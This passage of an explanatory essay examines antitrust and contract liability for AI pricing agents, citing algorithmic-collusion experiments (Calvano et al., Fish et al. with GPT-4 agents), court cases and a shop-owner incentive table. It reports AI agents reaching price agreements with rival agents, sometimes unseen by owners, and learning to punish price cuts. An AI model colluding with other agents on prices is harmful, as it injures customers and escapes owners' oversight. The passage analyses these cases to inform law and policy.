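Agreeing to fix prices is itself the offence, so a real firm could not use Sol's undercutting a day later as a defence. The US Federal Trade Commission has also treated an unaccepted invitation to fix prices as an unfair method of competition. Using software to carry out the agreement is not a defence either. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon Marketplace, pleaded guilty to agreeing with other sellers to coordinate their prices through pricing algorithms. People made that agreement, and it is less certain how courts would treat one that only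 the agents knew about, although companies are generally liable for what their employees do at work, even when they act against instructions.

Under EU competition law, a shop could face liability even if its agent merely receives an invitation to collude. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent the agencies that used it a message about a cap on online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in collusion unless they publicly distanced themselves, reported it, or rebutted the presumption with other evidence. But courts could not infer that an agency knew of the message just because it was sent. If a shop's agent reads a rival's proposal and no person sees it, a court would have to decide whether the shop knew of it.

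Agents can also reach high prices without making any proposal. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. Each program saw the last round's prices, chose its next price from a short list, and learned by trial and error which choices brought the most profit. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. The researchers measured the result as

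Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 when the programs earn as much as a single owner of all the firms would. With two programs, Δ averaged about 0.85. At that level, a firm that would earn $100 under competition and $150 as half of a monopoly would earn about $142.50. Δ fell to 0.64 with three programs and 0.56 with four, still far from the competitive level.

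The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other responded with its own cut, and over the next several rounds both returned to high prices. The programs had therefore learned to punish a price cut, whereas Opus 5 had merely matched Sol's price of $2.14. They also differed from the two Amazon sellers' repricing rules, which drove up the price of a book about flies without having learned to reward or punish anything.

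The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. For a shop that changes its prices once a day, 500,000 rounds would take more than 1,300 years, though a firm could train a program in simulation first. Language models need far fewer rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents based on GPT-4 in a similar market for 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and kept notes on their plans, but could not communicate with each other. They settled on prices well above the competitive level.

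Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 agents in a simulated market set higher prices when their prompt emphasised long-run profit than when it reminded them that lower prices usually sell more. With the long-run profit prompt, the agents' written plans also showed more concern about starting a price war. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, so an owner could cause higher prices with an innocent-looking instruction. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the exact prices matter less than the mechanism. Two identical agents in a simulation may also find it easier to coordinate than the varied sellers in a real market.

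US law generally permits this kind of result. A firm may observe its rivals' prices and choose its own, even if all the prices end up high, as long as the firms don't agree on them. EU law also generally requires some contact between firms to find a violation. Customers may be harmed as much as they were by Sol's $2.15 agreement, but a prosecutor who examined the programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment would find only prices, not an agreement.

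Recent legal changes mainly concern firms that use the same pricing tool. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), a US federal appeals court rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels had restrained trade simply by licensing the same pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. Neither prohibition appears to cover two shops whose separate agents learn to avoid price wars.

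### Liability and the incentive to set limits

Each of these legal rules changes what an owner gains from limiting an agent. Suppose that, without a price check, the shop's agent would sell ten items a year for $1 each and sixty for $13 each. Each item costs the shop $15, so the shop would lose $140 a year on the $1 sales and $120 on the $13 sales. The check costs $200 a year to maintain and prevents all of these sales.

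| Rule | Shop's yearly loss without the check | Is the $200 check worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop must honour every sale | $260 | Yes |
| The shop may cancel sales that the customer should have known were unexpected | $120 | No |
| No sale counts until a person confirms it | $0 | No |

The rule in the second row, which resembles the UNCITRAL rule, protects the shop from people like Bakke but gives it less reason to fix the agent, unless courts also decide that an owner without a price floor should have expected absurd sales. Under the third rule, the owner doesn't need the check because a person reviews every sale, but the shop will lose customers who won't wait. If a court orders the shop to honour every sale, an anxious owner may tell the agent to refuse all unusual offers, including the collector's $100.

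The majority's test in *Quoine* gives owners a reason not to read their agents' transcripts. An owner who never reads them may keep the money from customers who type an extra zero, while one who reads them and notices the pattern gains the knowledge that makes those sales open to challenge. Mance's test would remove this incentive because the result depends on what a reasonable trader would have noticed. It would also give owners more reason to add a confirmation message, since they could no longer count on keeping the proceeds of mistakes.

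Liability works best when it falls on someone who can easily prevent the error. A customer can't add a price check to the shop's software, but the owner or the firm that supplied the chat service can. An owner held liable to the customer, as Air Canada was by the tribunal, can still recover the loss from the supplier if their contract allows it. A supplier that has excluded all liability has less reason to include the check, and a small shop may not know that it needs one.

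An owner who keeps the profits from a price agreement and escapes liability by not knowing about it has an incentive to let agents email their competitors unsupervised. If the owner is liable regardless, it makes sense to block those emails or have software flag any mention of a rival's prices, since either precaution costs little. Such a precaution would have stopped the agreement at $2.15. It would not affect the programs in Calvano and colleagues' market, which never sent a message, and no current liability rule gives their owners much reason to make them compete harder.
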